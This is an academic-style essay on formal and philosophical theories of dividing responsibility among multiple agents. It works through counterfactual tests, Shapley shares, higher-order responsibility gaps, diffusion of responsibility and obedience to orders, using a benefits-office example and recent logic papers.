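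In one example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons the drink without the antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's *action* fixed, the bodyguard's choice caused the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked. If we hold the assassin's *policy* fixed, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead and the victim would still have died. Triantafyllou and colleagues prefer the second answer, because the bodyguard "had no control over the final outcome". The assassin poisoned the wine only after seeing the antidote go into the water, so it makes little sense to keep that action fixed once we move the antidote.

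The same reasoning supports holding the obedient clerk's policy fixed. The clerk refused the application after reading a rule that required refusal. If we change the rule, the clerk has different information, and we should ask what this clerk would have done with it. This clerk would have granted the application, so the director did make a difference. The bodyguard and the director get opposite results because the assassin works against the bodyguard, whereas the clerk carries out the director's wishes.

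Changing a policy can also have a much larger effect than changing an action. Suppose one clerk refuses all 25 late, documented applications, and the outcome we care about is that the office refused at least one of them. Preventing this outcome would require changing all 25 decisions, so each decision has a degree of only 1/25. But a different policy would have changed all 25 decisions, and so would a different rule from the director. If we treat the policy and the rule as variables, each has a degree of 1.

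If we don't treat policies as variables, we can add up each agent's own actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a version of the degree that measures the share of the required changes that belong to the agent. A clerk who made all 25 decisions has a degree of 25/25 = 1. If five clerks made five decisions each, each clerk has a degree of 5/25 = 1/5, while the director still has a degree of 1.

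This version wrongly rewards bad policies. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so at the first. If the assassin would not have used the second chance, only one action has to change, and the degree is 1. If the assassin would have tried again, two actions have to change, and the degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own further misdeeds, so the assassin's degree is 1 either way. Without this correction, a clerk who would have refused an applicant again on appeal would seem less responsible than one who would have relented.

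Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to test how often definitions of causation fail to account for changes in information. They simulated 50 games at each of five sizes and looked for the actions that stopped a team from winning. In half of the games with 12 actions, at least two actions counted as part of a cause under a leading definition of causation, even though the player would have had different information in the imagined alternative. Correcting such errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the method of attribution.

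### Sharing out a fixed total

Neither these degrees nor blameworthiness scores have to add up to a fixed total, but the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the gains from cooperation, does give each person a share of one. If people join a group one at a time, each person's share is the amount their arrival adds to what the group can achieve, averaged over every possible order of joining.

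In the signature variant, the only groups that can ensure a grant are the director and the clerk, the clerk and the supervisor, and all three together. The next table shows whose arrival first makes a grant certain.

| Order of arrival | Who makes the grant certain |
|---|---|
| Director, clerk, supervisor | Clerk |
| Director, supervisor, clerk | Clerk |
| Clerk, director, supervisor | Director |
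| Clerk, supervisor, director | Supervisor |
| Supervisor, director, clerk | Clerk |
| Supervisor, clerk, director | Clerk |

The clerk's share is 2/3, and the director and the supervisor have 1/6 each. This fits the fact that nobody can secure a grant without the clerk, whereas the director and the supervisor can replace each other.

These are shares of the power to grant, so they stay the same whatever people go on to do. If the clerk signs and the supervisor declines, it would be absurd to give the clerk two thirds of the responsibility for the refusal. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, solve this problem by starting from the strategies people actually followed. For any group A, they define v(A) as the lowest probability of the bad outcome if the members of A keep to their strategies and everyone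 else does their best to prevent it. With n people in total, person i's responsibility is:

Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J with i) − v(J) ]

The sum covers every group J that does not include i, and the factorials give the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of J come before i.

In Mu and Najib's example, two autonomous vehicles crash at a snowy junction after neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. A crash happens only if neither stops, so v is 1 for both vehicles together, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the empty group. The first vehicle's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first is more responsible because it had a better chance of stopping. The total is 0.88 instead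 of 1 because there would have been a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

With two agents, the Shapley value makes each person's share the average of two quantities. The first is how far the person's conduct made the outcome unavoidable for the other person, which resembles the seeing-to-it test. The second is how far the person could have reduced the outcome's probability if the other person's actions had stayed the same, which resembles the causal test.

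We can now compare three measures for the director who writes "refuse late applications". The table excludes "grant" from the bound clerk's model.

| Clerk | Responsible on the strategic test | Degree: director, clerk | Shapley share: director, clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound clerk | Director | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Free clerk who would follow any rule | Clerk | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Free clerk who would refuse under any rule | Clerk | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

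If the free clerk follows any rule only 95% of the time, the Shapley shares are 0.45 for the director and 0.5 for the clerk. This small chance of disobedience barely affects the director's share, but under the strategic test it removes the director's responsibility completely.

Mu and Najib's formula also gives sensible results when the supervisor refuses. Suppose the director requires two signatures, the clerk signs and would have signed under either procedure, and the supervisor declines. The clerk gets 0, and the director and the supervisor get 1/2 each, because blocking the grant took both the extra requirement and the missing signature.

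Responsibility is harder to divide when the director asks for two signatures, the clerk declines, and the supervisor would have declined too. If the clerk would have declined whether one or two signatures were required, the clerk gets 2/3 of the responsibility, and the director and the supervisor get 1/6 each. If the clerk would have signed had one signature been enough, the director gets 2/3 and the clerk gets 1/6. Both results are reasonable, but the visible events are the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out what the clerk would have done if the director had asked for only one signature.

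Using a fixed total has a more general drawback. Each of the two snipers gets 1/2, but if a third had fired an equally fatal shot at the same moment, each would get 1/3. It seems wrong that murderers can reduce their responsibility by involving another killer. Braham and van Hees mention that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued against treating moral responsibility as shares of a fixed sum. The Shapley value is probably better suited to dividing a compensation bill, where the payments must add up to the total, than to deciding how much blame each person deserves.

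### Requiring both a cause and an alternative

In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) distinguish causal from strategic responsibility and then ask which agents have both. They use a logic in which all agents move at once at each step. They find causes by working backwards from the outcome, first to the smallest sets of moves that would have produced it, then to the earlier moves that made those moves possible or effective. They replace every irrelevant move with "wait".

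In the main example, Suzy has two small stones and needs to hit a bottle with both to break it. Billy has one large stone that can break it alone. Suzy picks up her stones and throws the first while Billy picks up his. After a pause, she throws the second as Billy throws his, and the bottle breaks. Under the analysis, these actions form two separate causal chains: Suzy picking up her stones and throwing twice, and Billy picking up his stone and throwing once. Either chain would have broken the bottle without the other. Suzy and Billy are therefore each causally responsible, but not as a group, because a group's members must all contribute to the same chain.

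In this account, a person or group is strategically responsible for an outcome if they could have avoided it while everyone else kept to their strategies. Despite the name, this is close to what Baier and colleagues call causal responsibility. The two kinds of responsibility differ in an example of attempted murder. Two killers each put half of a lethal dose in a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have.

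| Who | Causally responsible | Strategically responsible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

The combined test correctly identifies the killers as responsible and clears the innocent waiter. It also clears the guard, because doing nothing never counts as a cause in this account. That result is more doubtful, since stopping murders is presumably part of the guard's job. Karimian and colleagues suggest that adding obligations to the account might help with cases like this. They leave open how to divide responsibility within a group such as the two killers.

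In the benefits office, the bound clerk is in the waiter's position. The click was part of the causal chain, but the clerk could not avoid the refusal. The director has both kinds of responsibility, because the rule made "refuse" the only available move and a different rule would have led to a grant. If the clerk is free but follows any rule, the clerk has both kinds, and the director is in the guard's position. A kinder rule would have prevented the refusal, but the clerk could have pressed "refuse" under any rule, so writing this one did not make the click possible and is not part of the chain. A structural causal model does count the rule as a cause, because its equations include the clerk's habit of following rules. If the clerk refused only because the rule required it, leaving the rule out of the causes seems wrong, since the director, unlike the guard, did something that the clerk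 acted on.

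## Responsibility for the decision procedure itself

When the director asks for two signatures and the clerk declines, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the refusal. It seems natural to blame the procedure, and therefore whoever set it up. Some recent work defines this idea precisely in terms of who could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for a bad outcome.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an example with two factories on a river. It takes 15 kilograms of pollutant to kill the fish, and each factory has 20 kilograms that it can dump or keep. The responsibility gap is the set of courses of events in which the fish die and no individual is counterfactually responsible.

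| Who dumps | Responsible if they decide simultaneously | Responsible if A decides first and B sees the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | Nobody | B |
| Only A | Nobody | Nobody |
| Both | Nobody | Nobody |

If the factories decide simultaneously, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump. If B decides second, it can save the fish whenever A doesn't dump, so B is responsible if it dumps anyway. Ordering the decisions therefore shrinks the gap from three courses of events to two. Jiang and Naumov point out that road rules work similarly. A give-way sign determines which driver has to decide based on what the other does, and so which driver is responsible for a crash.

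### Responsibility for the gap

A dumps in both of the courses of events that remain in the gap. If A had held back, the fish might still have died, but B would then have been responsible. A is therefore second-order responsible, which means that nobody is counterfactually responsible for the bad outcome and A could have guaranteed that this gap didn't arise.

The same step can be repeated. Let G₀ be all the courses of events that end badly. Then:

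G_d = the courses of events in G_{d−1} during which nobody could have guaranteed avoiding G_{d−1}

G₁ is the ordinary responsibility gap, G₂ is the second-order gap, and so on. An agent has responsibility of order d if the actual course of events is in G_{d−1} and the agent could have guaranteed avoiding G_{d−1}. First-order responsibility is counterfactual responsibility.

If a third factory, C, also has 20 kilograms and decides last, the fish die in seven of the eight possible courses of events. Six of these are in the ordinary gap, four are in the second-order gap, and none is in the third-order gap.

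| First factory to dump | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | First |
| B | B | Second |
| A | A | Third |

If A holds back and B dumps, B could have left C responsible for any deaths by not dumping. If A dumps, A isn't second-order responsible, because B could still have dumped and created a gap if A had held back. But A is third-order responsible, because holding back would have guaranteed that somebody had first- or second-order responsibility.

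A killed the fish single-handedly, although "third-order" makes its responsibility sound remote. The order measures only how many steps of reasoning it takes to reach A, so a higher order doesn't mean less blame. A simpler test would be to look for the factory that removed the last chance of a good outcome, and it would pick out the same factory in every row.

Higher orders of responsibility are more useful when the person they identify was less directly involved. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it to anyone, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair was ill and nobody had appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap.

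### The director and the two signatures

The signature variant has a gap of this kind, and both the director and the clerk could have avoided it.

| How the refusal happens | First-order responsible | Second-order responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Director asks for one signature, clerk declines | Clerk | Nobody |
| Director asks for two, clerk declines | Nobody | Director and clerk |
| Director asks for two, clerk signs, supervisor declines | Supervisor | Nobody |

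If the director had asked for one signature, the clerk could have granted the application alone and would have been responsible for any refusal. If the clerk had given the first of two required signatures, the supervisor would have had that power and responsibility. So the director and the clerk are both second-order responsible for the refusal in the middle row. The supervisor isn't, because the file never arrived and the supervisor could do nothing to change that.

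This fits the view that the director is at fault for the procedure, but the fault is peculiar. A director who knows that the clerk will decline can avoid second-order responsibility by asking for one signature, which does not help the applicant. A clerk can avoid it by signing and passing the file to a supervisor who always declines. Having somebody to hold responsible is valuable because that person has a reason to behave better next time, but it does not in itself prevent the refusal.

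The director also has no second-order responsibility when a free clerk obediently follows a bad rule. The clerk could have granted the application, so there is no gap, and the director has no responsibility of any order.

Shi introduced the hierarchy of gaps with the Montana clemency case, modeling the legislature as the agent that moves first. The legislature can let the Governor decide alone or keep the procedure in which the Board must first recommend clemency. If it keeps the old procedure and the Board denies the petition, nobody is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison, but the legislature and the Board are both responsible for this gap. By approving the bill, the Montana House helped prevent the gap, perhaps without intending to.

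The signature variant has the same structure, except that the clerk can guarantee a refusal whatever the director asks for. The clerk who declines is therefore responsible for seeing to the refusal, even though nobody is counterfactually responsible. In Montana, the Board can't guarantee at the start that Beach stays in prison, because the legislature might bypass it, so nobody is responsible under either test. Shi proves that this can't happen in a game with two agents who move in turn if the outcome was avoidable. In the smaller game between the Board and the Governor, the Board is responsible for seeing to it that Beach stays in prison when it denies the petition. Adding the legislature removes that responsibility, although the Board does the same thing.

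### How many orders are enough

Suppose n agents each act once, in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov prove that if at least one combination of actions would have avoided the bad outcome, the n-th order gap is empty, meaning that whenever the bad outcome occurs, at least one agent has responsibility of order n or lower.

The proof starts with a combination of actions that avoids the bad outcome, called the good plan, and works backwards from the last agent. If everyone except the last agent followed the plan, the last agent could have completed it and is first-order responsible for the bad outcome. If everyone except the last two followed it, the second-to-last agent could have followed it too, and then the last agent would have been responsible for any bad outcome. So either somebody is first-order responsible for what actually happened, or the second-to-last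 agent is second-order responsible. Each further step back adds at most one order. After n steps, the proof has covered the cases in which nobody followed the plan.

Responsibility requires that a good plan exists. If a statute forced the office to refuse late applications whatever anyone in it did, there would be no good plan, and nobody in the office would be responsible at any order.

Shi had proved a weaker bound for games in which the same agent may move several times. In these games, the gap is empty once the order reaches one less than the number of possible courses of events, because each new order removes at least one course of events until the gap is empty. For ten agents who each make one yes-or-no decision, Shi's bound is 1,023 and Jiang and Naumov's is 10.

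Often far fewer orders are enough. Suppose factory A has 20 kilograms but B and C have only 10 each, so the fish die if A dumps or if both B and C do. When only B and C dump, each could have saved the fish, so both are first-order responsible. When A dumps, A is second-order responsible, because not dumping would have guaranteed that B and C were responsible for any deaths. The second-order gap is therefore empty with these three agents.

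Someone designing a procedure may want to know whether responsibility of a particular order, d, is enough to close the gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π_{2d+1}-complete when a logical formula describes which combinations of actions are acceptable. The subscript counts the alternating "for every" and "there is" steps in the check. There is no ordinary gap if, for every bad course of events, there is an agent with an action that would have led to an acceptable result for every later action by the others. This check has three steps, so the problem is in Π₃. Checking whether second-order responsibility closes the gap takes five steps, and each further order adds two.

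"Complete" means that the problem belongs to its class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A method that is fast for all procedures can exist only if P = NP, which is an open question. This difficulty matters for procedures with a short description but many agents. Given a list of every possible course of events, Shi's method takes time proportional to the list's length for any fixed order. But 30 officials who each make one yes-or-no decision produce more than a billion courses of events. The three people in the signature variant produce only five, so we could check them by hand.

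### Avoiding both gaps and shared responsibility

A procedure is gap-free if every bad outcome has at least one person counterfactually responsible for it. It has diffusion of responsibility if two or more people can be responsible for the same outcome. Diffusion can be a problem because each person can blame the others or wait for them to act.

Changing the order of decisions can sometimes remove both responsibility gaps and diffusion. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The judges disqualify the team unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If all three choose separately, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and then Charles can each match her, so both are responsible if neither does, which is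 diffusion. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so only she is responsible for a disqualification.

Having agents decide in sequence doesn't always prevent a responsibility gap. When the Board and the Governor must both support clemency, there is a gap whichever of them goes first. Deciding in sequence also can't remove diffusion that exists when everybody decides simultaneously, because anyone who could prevent the outcome without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing them.

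A procedure may leave exactly one person responsible, but that may be the wrong person. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, based on a real accident, Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the lorry could not have stopped in time, but the uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on. The uncle is therefore the only person responsible, so there is no gap or diffusion, but blaming someone for braking at a yellow light would be harsh.

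The requirement to avoid diffusion is much more restrictive when it applies to every outcome, good or bad. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves. They call an agent a dictator if that agent can guarantee any possible decision. They prove that a two-agent procedure without diffusion must have a dictator from the start. With more agents, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship, meaning that every course of events reaches a point where one agent can guarantee any possible decision.

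They illustrate diffusion with American legislation, treating Congress as a single agent. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

The signature variant isn't an elected dictatorship, because if the clerk declines to give the first of the two signatures, nobody has at any point been able to guarantee whichever decision they chose. By the theorem, the variant must therefore have diffusion somewhere. It occurs only in grants, never in refusals: when a grant has two signatures, the clerk and the supervisor are both responsible for it, since each could have prevented it. If everyone wanted the grant, this is only shared credit, and the office may not mind.

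A director could avoid both gaps and diffusion by assigning each file to either the clerk or the supervisor, who then decides it alone. Whoever gets the file is responsible for the decision. The director is not responsible at any order, even if they assign the file to someone known to be careless.

### Responsibility for different parts of an outcome

Braham and van Hees's theorem about dictatorship uses their weaker definition of responsibility, which requires that people could have avoided contributing to the outcome, not that they could have prevented it.

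Under this definition, different people may be responsible for different features of one outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee chooses among Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair, who voted for Ben, breaks it in his favour. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have been less likely to contribute to that, but is not responsible for it hiring a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

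The theorem is that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes must have a dictator if it never has fragmentation and somebody is always responsible for every feature of the outcome. It doesn't apply to an office that can only grant or refuse a benefit. If the office could also award half the benefit, the theorem would apply, and an office without a dictator would have to accept either fragmentation or gaps in responsibility.

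Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid gaps, which can let managers escape responsibility after serious disasters. Fragmentation often just reflects people's different roles, but it makes it harder to compare how much each person is responsible for. The theorem shows only that at least one combination of choices causes trouble, and that combination may be very unlikely.

Whether a committee has gaps also depends on how it combines its members' opinions. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) confirm that cases like Pettit's three workers have no gap if members may reasonably vote against their own beliefs. They extend this result to every procedure with a monotonic decision function, roughly one in which each criterion always counts in the same direction. But they show that some other procedures have gaps even if voting untruthfully is acceptable.

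### Several responsible people as a safeguard

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a goal. A procedure has k-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least k people are counterfactually responsible. One-oversight means there is no responsibility gap. With two-oversight, harm requires at least two people to pass up a chance to prevent it, so one careless or malicious person can't cause it alone.

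Mohsen and Naumov keep the possible moves fixed and ask whether giving the decisions to different people would achieve k-oversight. When people move in turn and no position can recur, their method amounts to scoring each point in the procedure, starting from the end:

- A harmful ending scores 0 and a harmless one scores infinity.
- A decision point scores either the highest score it can lead to or one more than the lowest, whichever is smaller.

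The score at the start is the largest k that any distribution of the decisions can achieve. Mohsen and Naumov prove that k people are always enough to achieve it, and that a computer can find a suitable distribution in polynomial time, which grows fairly slowly with the size of the procedure.

If a refusal is the harmful outcome, the signature variant scores 1. We can close its gap by giving one person both the director's and the clerk's decisions, or both the clerk's and the supervisor's. Combining the director's and the supervisor's doesn't work, because the clerk can still decline to give the first of the two signatures. Letting one person give both signatures, however, defeats the purpose of requiring a second.

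No redistribution gives the signature variant two-oversight, because the clerk can cause a refusal with a single decision. The office has to change the moves instead. For example, it could let the clerk grant an application alone but send each refusal to a reviewer, who can still grant the application. The reviewer's decision then scores 1 and the clerk's scores 2, so both are responsible for every refusal. The office now needs the second signature to refuse an application instead of to grant one, which protects applicants.

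However, this procedure has a gap for wrongful grants. A clerk who grants a fraudulent application isn't counterfactually responsible, because the reviewer might have granted it even if the clerk had refused. Jiang and Naumov report that Naumov and Tao also showed that if everyone in a procedure knows all the earlier moves, and there is no gap for either of two decisions, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship. The office therefore has to choose which mistake it wants somebody to be responsible for, unless somebody always ends up with the power to decide alone.

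Mohsen and Naumov consider teams of AI agents as well as people. In one of their examples, six factories must each dump waste into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if four factories dump there. A single AI agent directing all six could kill the fish by mistake. If two agents each direct a different three factories, either can save the fish whatever the other does, so both are responsible for any deaths.

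Having two responsible people seems reasonable when mistakes are common and each can check the other's work. But the theorem doesn't show that they will check. If each relies on the other, two people could be less careful than one, which is the worry about diffusion of responsibility.

### Holding a group responsible

Another way to deal with a gap is to hold a group responsible. Under the usual definition, the responsible groups are the smallest ones that could have prevented the outcome. Suppose factory A holds back, and then B and C both dump their 20 kilograms. Neither B nor C alone could have guaranteed that the fish would live, but together they could have, so the pair is responsible. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can blame each other, whereas second-order responsibility identifies B alone.

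The two approaches also differ when the clerk declines the first of two signatures. The clerk could have guaranteed a grant together with either the director or the supervisor, so group responsibility includes the supervisor, who never saw the file. Second-order responsibility leaves the supervisor out, which seems better if we want to know whose conduct to examine.

However, group responsibility keeps the focus on the refusal itself, and some failures are failures to coordinate. The type of group also matters. Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* distinguishes diffuse, teleological and agential collectives, and separates causal, moral and prospective responsibility. The benefits office has its own procedures for making decisions, so it can more plausibly bear moral responsibility than a clerk and a supervisor who happen to handle the same file.

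### The designer outside the model

Most of these theorems take the procedure as given. Jiang and Naumov's definition of a procedure includes the sequence in which people act, and Mohsen and Naumov give a method for redistributing decisions without saying who applies it. Whoever chose the sequence or redistributed the decisions is not one of the agents, so they can't be responsible at any order. Shi's legislature is an exception because choosing the procedure is one of the moves in the game.

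Including the designer in the model can change the result completely. The director of the free clerk had no counterfactual responsibility because the director could choose only the rule. That could change if the director also chose whether the software enforces the rule.

| What the director can choose | Responsible when a free clerk refuses the late, documented application |
|---|---|
| Only the rule | Clerk |
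| The rule and whether software enforces it | Director and clerk |

In the second row, the director could have guaranteed a grant by choosing a rule that allows late, documented applications and having the software enforce it. The director is therefore first-order responsible, along with the clerk. The same reasoning applies to a director who adds a "grant" button just to shift responsibility onto the clerks. If adding the button is a move in the game, the director remains responsible for the refusals that follow, and we don't need to predict whether the clerks would have obeyed a more lenient rule.

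But the larger model can also assign too much responsibility. Suppose the director writes a generous rule and leaves the clerks free to handle unusual cases, and one clerk defies the rule and refuses the application out of spite. Under the test, the director is responsible here too, because the director could have prevented the refusal by binding every clerk. If we added a legislature that could have imposed the same software on the office, it would also be responsible. To excuse either of them, we would have to judge whether it was reasonable to leave the clerks free, which is not part of the test.

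## Arguments about responsibility for writing and for applying a rule

We have to look at the office's rules as a whole to judge whether the director should have left the clerks free, but only at one file to judge a clerk who refused an application. John Rawls argued in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) that these two tasks call for different kinds of reasons. In his example, a son asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father replies that J robbed a bank. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. The judge who sentences J considers J's past conduct, while the legislator who decides whether to have prisons considers their future effects.

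The clerk at the benefits office can explain the refusal by saying that the application was late. The director has to explain why there is a deadline, perhaps by saying that the office can't plan its budget without one.

Rawls separated the reasons a person can give when applying a rule from the reasons for having the rule. He did not divide responsibility in the same way, so his distinction does not establish that the director answers for the rule and the clerk answers only for applying it correctly. He compared people who hold an office to players in a game. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, we would assume it was a joke. Anyone can argue that four strikes would make baseball a better game, but they are then speaking as a reformer. Rawls insisted that this was not a conservative view, because people can be as radical as they like about the practice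 itself.

So "the application was late" shows that the refusal followed the rule, but not that the clerk was right to keep following it. Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, makes a similar objection to Rawls's example of someone making a will. A person who wants a valid will has to follow the legal formalities, but whether there are good moral reasons to comply fully with a practice is always a further question. Rawls thought that practices define relatively few actions in moral life, and that his account was more relevant to law.

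### Who answers for an obedient refusal

A clerk who is free to depart from a bad rule but obediently follows it is harder to judge than one who dislikes the rule but has to follow it, or one who is free to depart from a generous rule and defies it out of spite.

On one view, whoever controls the case is responsible for it. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, discusses a version of this view from Anglo-American criminal law called the autonomy doctrine. If one person starts a harmful chain of events and a second person then freely commits the harmful act, responsibility passes from the first to the second. The second person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and not under pressure that the first person created. The free clerk meets these conditions, so the director is not responsible. This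 is the same awkward result as under the strategic test, which cleared a director who added a "grant" button that nobody pressed. But under the doctrine, a director who threatens clerks with reprimands does at least remain responsible.

Another view is that whoever controls the rule is responsible. Rawls mentioned that the legislator's office might seem more fundamental, because the judge carries out the legislator's will. He was comparing theories of punishment, but someone could make the same argument about blame. If the clerk is only carrying out the director's will, the refusal is really the director's. But this would excuse people who obediently do terrible things.

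Blomberg argues that when one person leads another to cause harm, both can be fully responsible. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of a man called Omar, who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him. In both cases, Stringer directly controls only a small movement of his lips or finger, and the rest depends on the world. In both, he intends the death, foresees roughly how it will happen, and causes it. If he is fully to blame for the death when he fires the gun, it is hard to see why he would be less to blame when he tells Omar the truth.

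Omar is fully to blame as well. Blomberg rejects the "pie-model", in which each wrong comes with a fixed amount of blame and a bigger slice for one person leaves less for another. The Shapley value had this problem when it reduced each sniper's share because another sniper joined. On Blomberg's account, a person's blame depends on their own intentions and foresight. If Omar kills Mouzone more brutally than Stringer could have expected, only Omar is to blame for the brutality.

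Some philosophers object that a free person is too unreliable a link in the causal chain. Omar, for example, might have changed his mind if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that the responsible agent is the one whose behaviour most robustly caused the result, meaning that it would still have done so if circumstances had been different. Blomberg replies that foresight matters more than robustness. A serial killer who uses an absurdly complicated machine is still a murderer, even if the smallest change would have made it fail.

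A director whose clerks follow any rule 95% of the time can predict a refusal better than Stringer can predict a killing. But Stringer intends the killing, whereas most directors don't intend to turn away people who deserve help. Blomberg thinks people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing are also responsible for it, but less than fully to blame. So a director who chose an early deadline to keep poor applicants out could be fully to blame for the refusals, while one who forgot that some applicants would be in hospital would be less to blame.

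This account also handles the case of the spiteful clerk better than the strategic test does. A director who neither intended the refusal nor had any reason to expect it is not to blame, even if they could have prevented it by binding every clerk.

In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) use stit logic to define first what it is for one agent to influence another, and then the responsibility people have when they cause someone else to commit a violation. They connect this responsibility with that of accomplices in law. In the benefits office, a clerk who obeys the director violates none of the office's own rules. We therefore need a standard from outside the office, such as a statute or a moral duty, to say that the director influenced the clerk to commit a violation.

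### Costs, knowledge and the power to repeal

A free clerk who faces a reprimand for granting an application has the same two options as one who faces no reprimand, so measures based on option sets treat them alike. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, take such penalties into account by letting people offer excuses. An accuser points to another strategy that would have prevented the outcome, given what everyone else did. The accused person is liable only if that strategy would have turned out at least as well as the one they chose, however the others had acted. Parker and colleagues compare results using the person's own values, ranked from most to least important.

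If granting a late application always brings a reprimand, a clerk who cares most about avoiding reprimands has an excuse for refusing, but a clerk who cares more about applicants does not, because granting is better by that clerk's own values. This seems backwards, and it would be better to use the values the clerk should have had. The test is also very lenient, because the clerk has an excuse if granting would have been worse in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula avoids this by weighing the drawbacks of the alternative against how much it would have helped.

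Even the bound clerk can usually resign. If another clerk would then confirm the same refusal, resigning does nothing for the applicant, so the option to resign doesn't count under a test based on the power to prevent the outcome. It would count under Braham and van Hees's account, because a clerk who resigns avoids contributing to the refusal. But their account also takes into consideration what we can reasonably demand, and it is more reasonable to demand a resignation from someone with savings and another job offer than from someone whose family depends on the wage.

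The director and the clerk also know different things. In *Morality as Legislation*, Tuckness describes a legislator deciding whether to give immigration officials more freedom to grant asylum. The legislator is thinking of refugees from one civil war, but the law would apply to people from every country, and some of the officials using it may be biased or make mistakes. A rule-writer therefore has to predict how others will handle a class of cases, whereas a rule-applier can find out about the person in front of them.

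The director may have better grounds than the clerk for expecting that the rule will wrong somebody. This may weaken the director's excuse that only the clerk can know that this applicant was in hospital on the day of the deadline. Suppose that 2% of late, documented applicants were in hospital, and that 50 clerks each handle 20 such applications a year. The chance that a particular clerk sees none of these applicants in a year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance that the whole office sees none among its 1,000 applications is about two in a billion. A director who knows the 2% figure can expect about 20 wrongful refusals a year.

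Not knowing which applicants a rule will affect is a poor excuse for its writer. A manufacturer who knowingly sells contaminated food is responsible for the harm even without knowing who will eat it.

The number of cases matters in another way if blame is not a fixed total. The director and a clerk could be equally to blame for a particular refusal, but the director would be to blame for about 20 refusals and the average clerk for fewer than one.

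A rule also stays in force until somebody changes it. Suppose the director could not have foreseen the first wrongful refusal but learned of it when the applicant appealed. If the director can repeal the rule and doesn't, ignorance is no excuse for the refusals that follow. The same is true of a new director who inherits the rule. If the clerks are bound by it, the new director can prevent future refusals and so has most of the control. The retired director who wrote the rule can no longer prevent them, but may still be to blame for having written it.

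### Acting under orders

The standard case for testing whether obedience excuses wrongdoing is a soldier who commits a crime on a superior's orders. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, ruled out superior orders as a defence but allowed judges to reduce the punishment because of them. When the United Nations' International Law Commission restated this principle in 1950, it added the condition that a moral choice had in fact been possible. That condition is close to the distinction between the free clerk and the bound clerk.

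The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient toward subordinates. An order can excuse subordinates who had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, provided it was not manifestly unlawful. The statute treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful. It also makes people criminally responsible for ordering a crime that somebody else carries out. An international court can therefore convict both the commander and the soldier, as we would expect from Blomberg's view.

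Philosophers disagree about why giving an order makes someone responsible. In another version of Blomberg's example, Stringer leads a criminal gang and orders Omar to kill Mouzone. Saba Bazargan-Forward and David Atenasio would say Stringer is responsible because he authorised Omar to act on his behalf. Blomberg thinks Stringer's authority matters only because it lets him foresee that Omar will obey. If that is right, a director who can predict how clerks will respond to a friendly suggestion is as responsible for the results as one who issues a binding rule.

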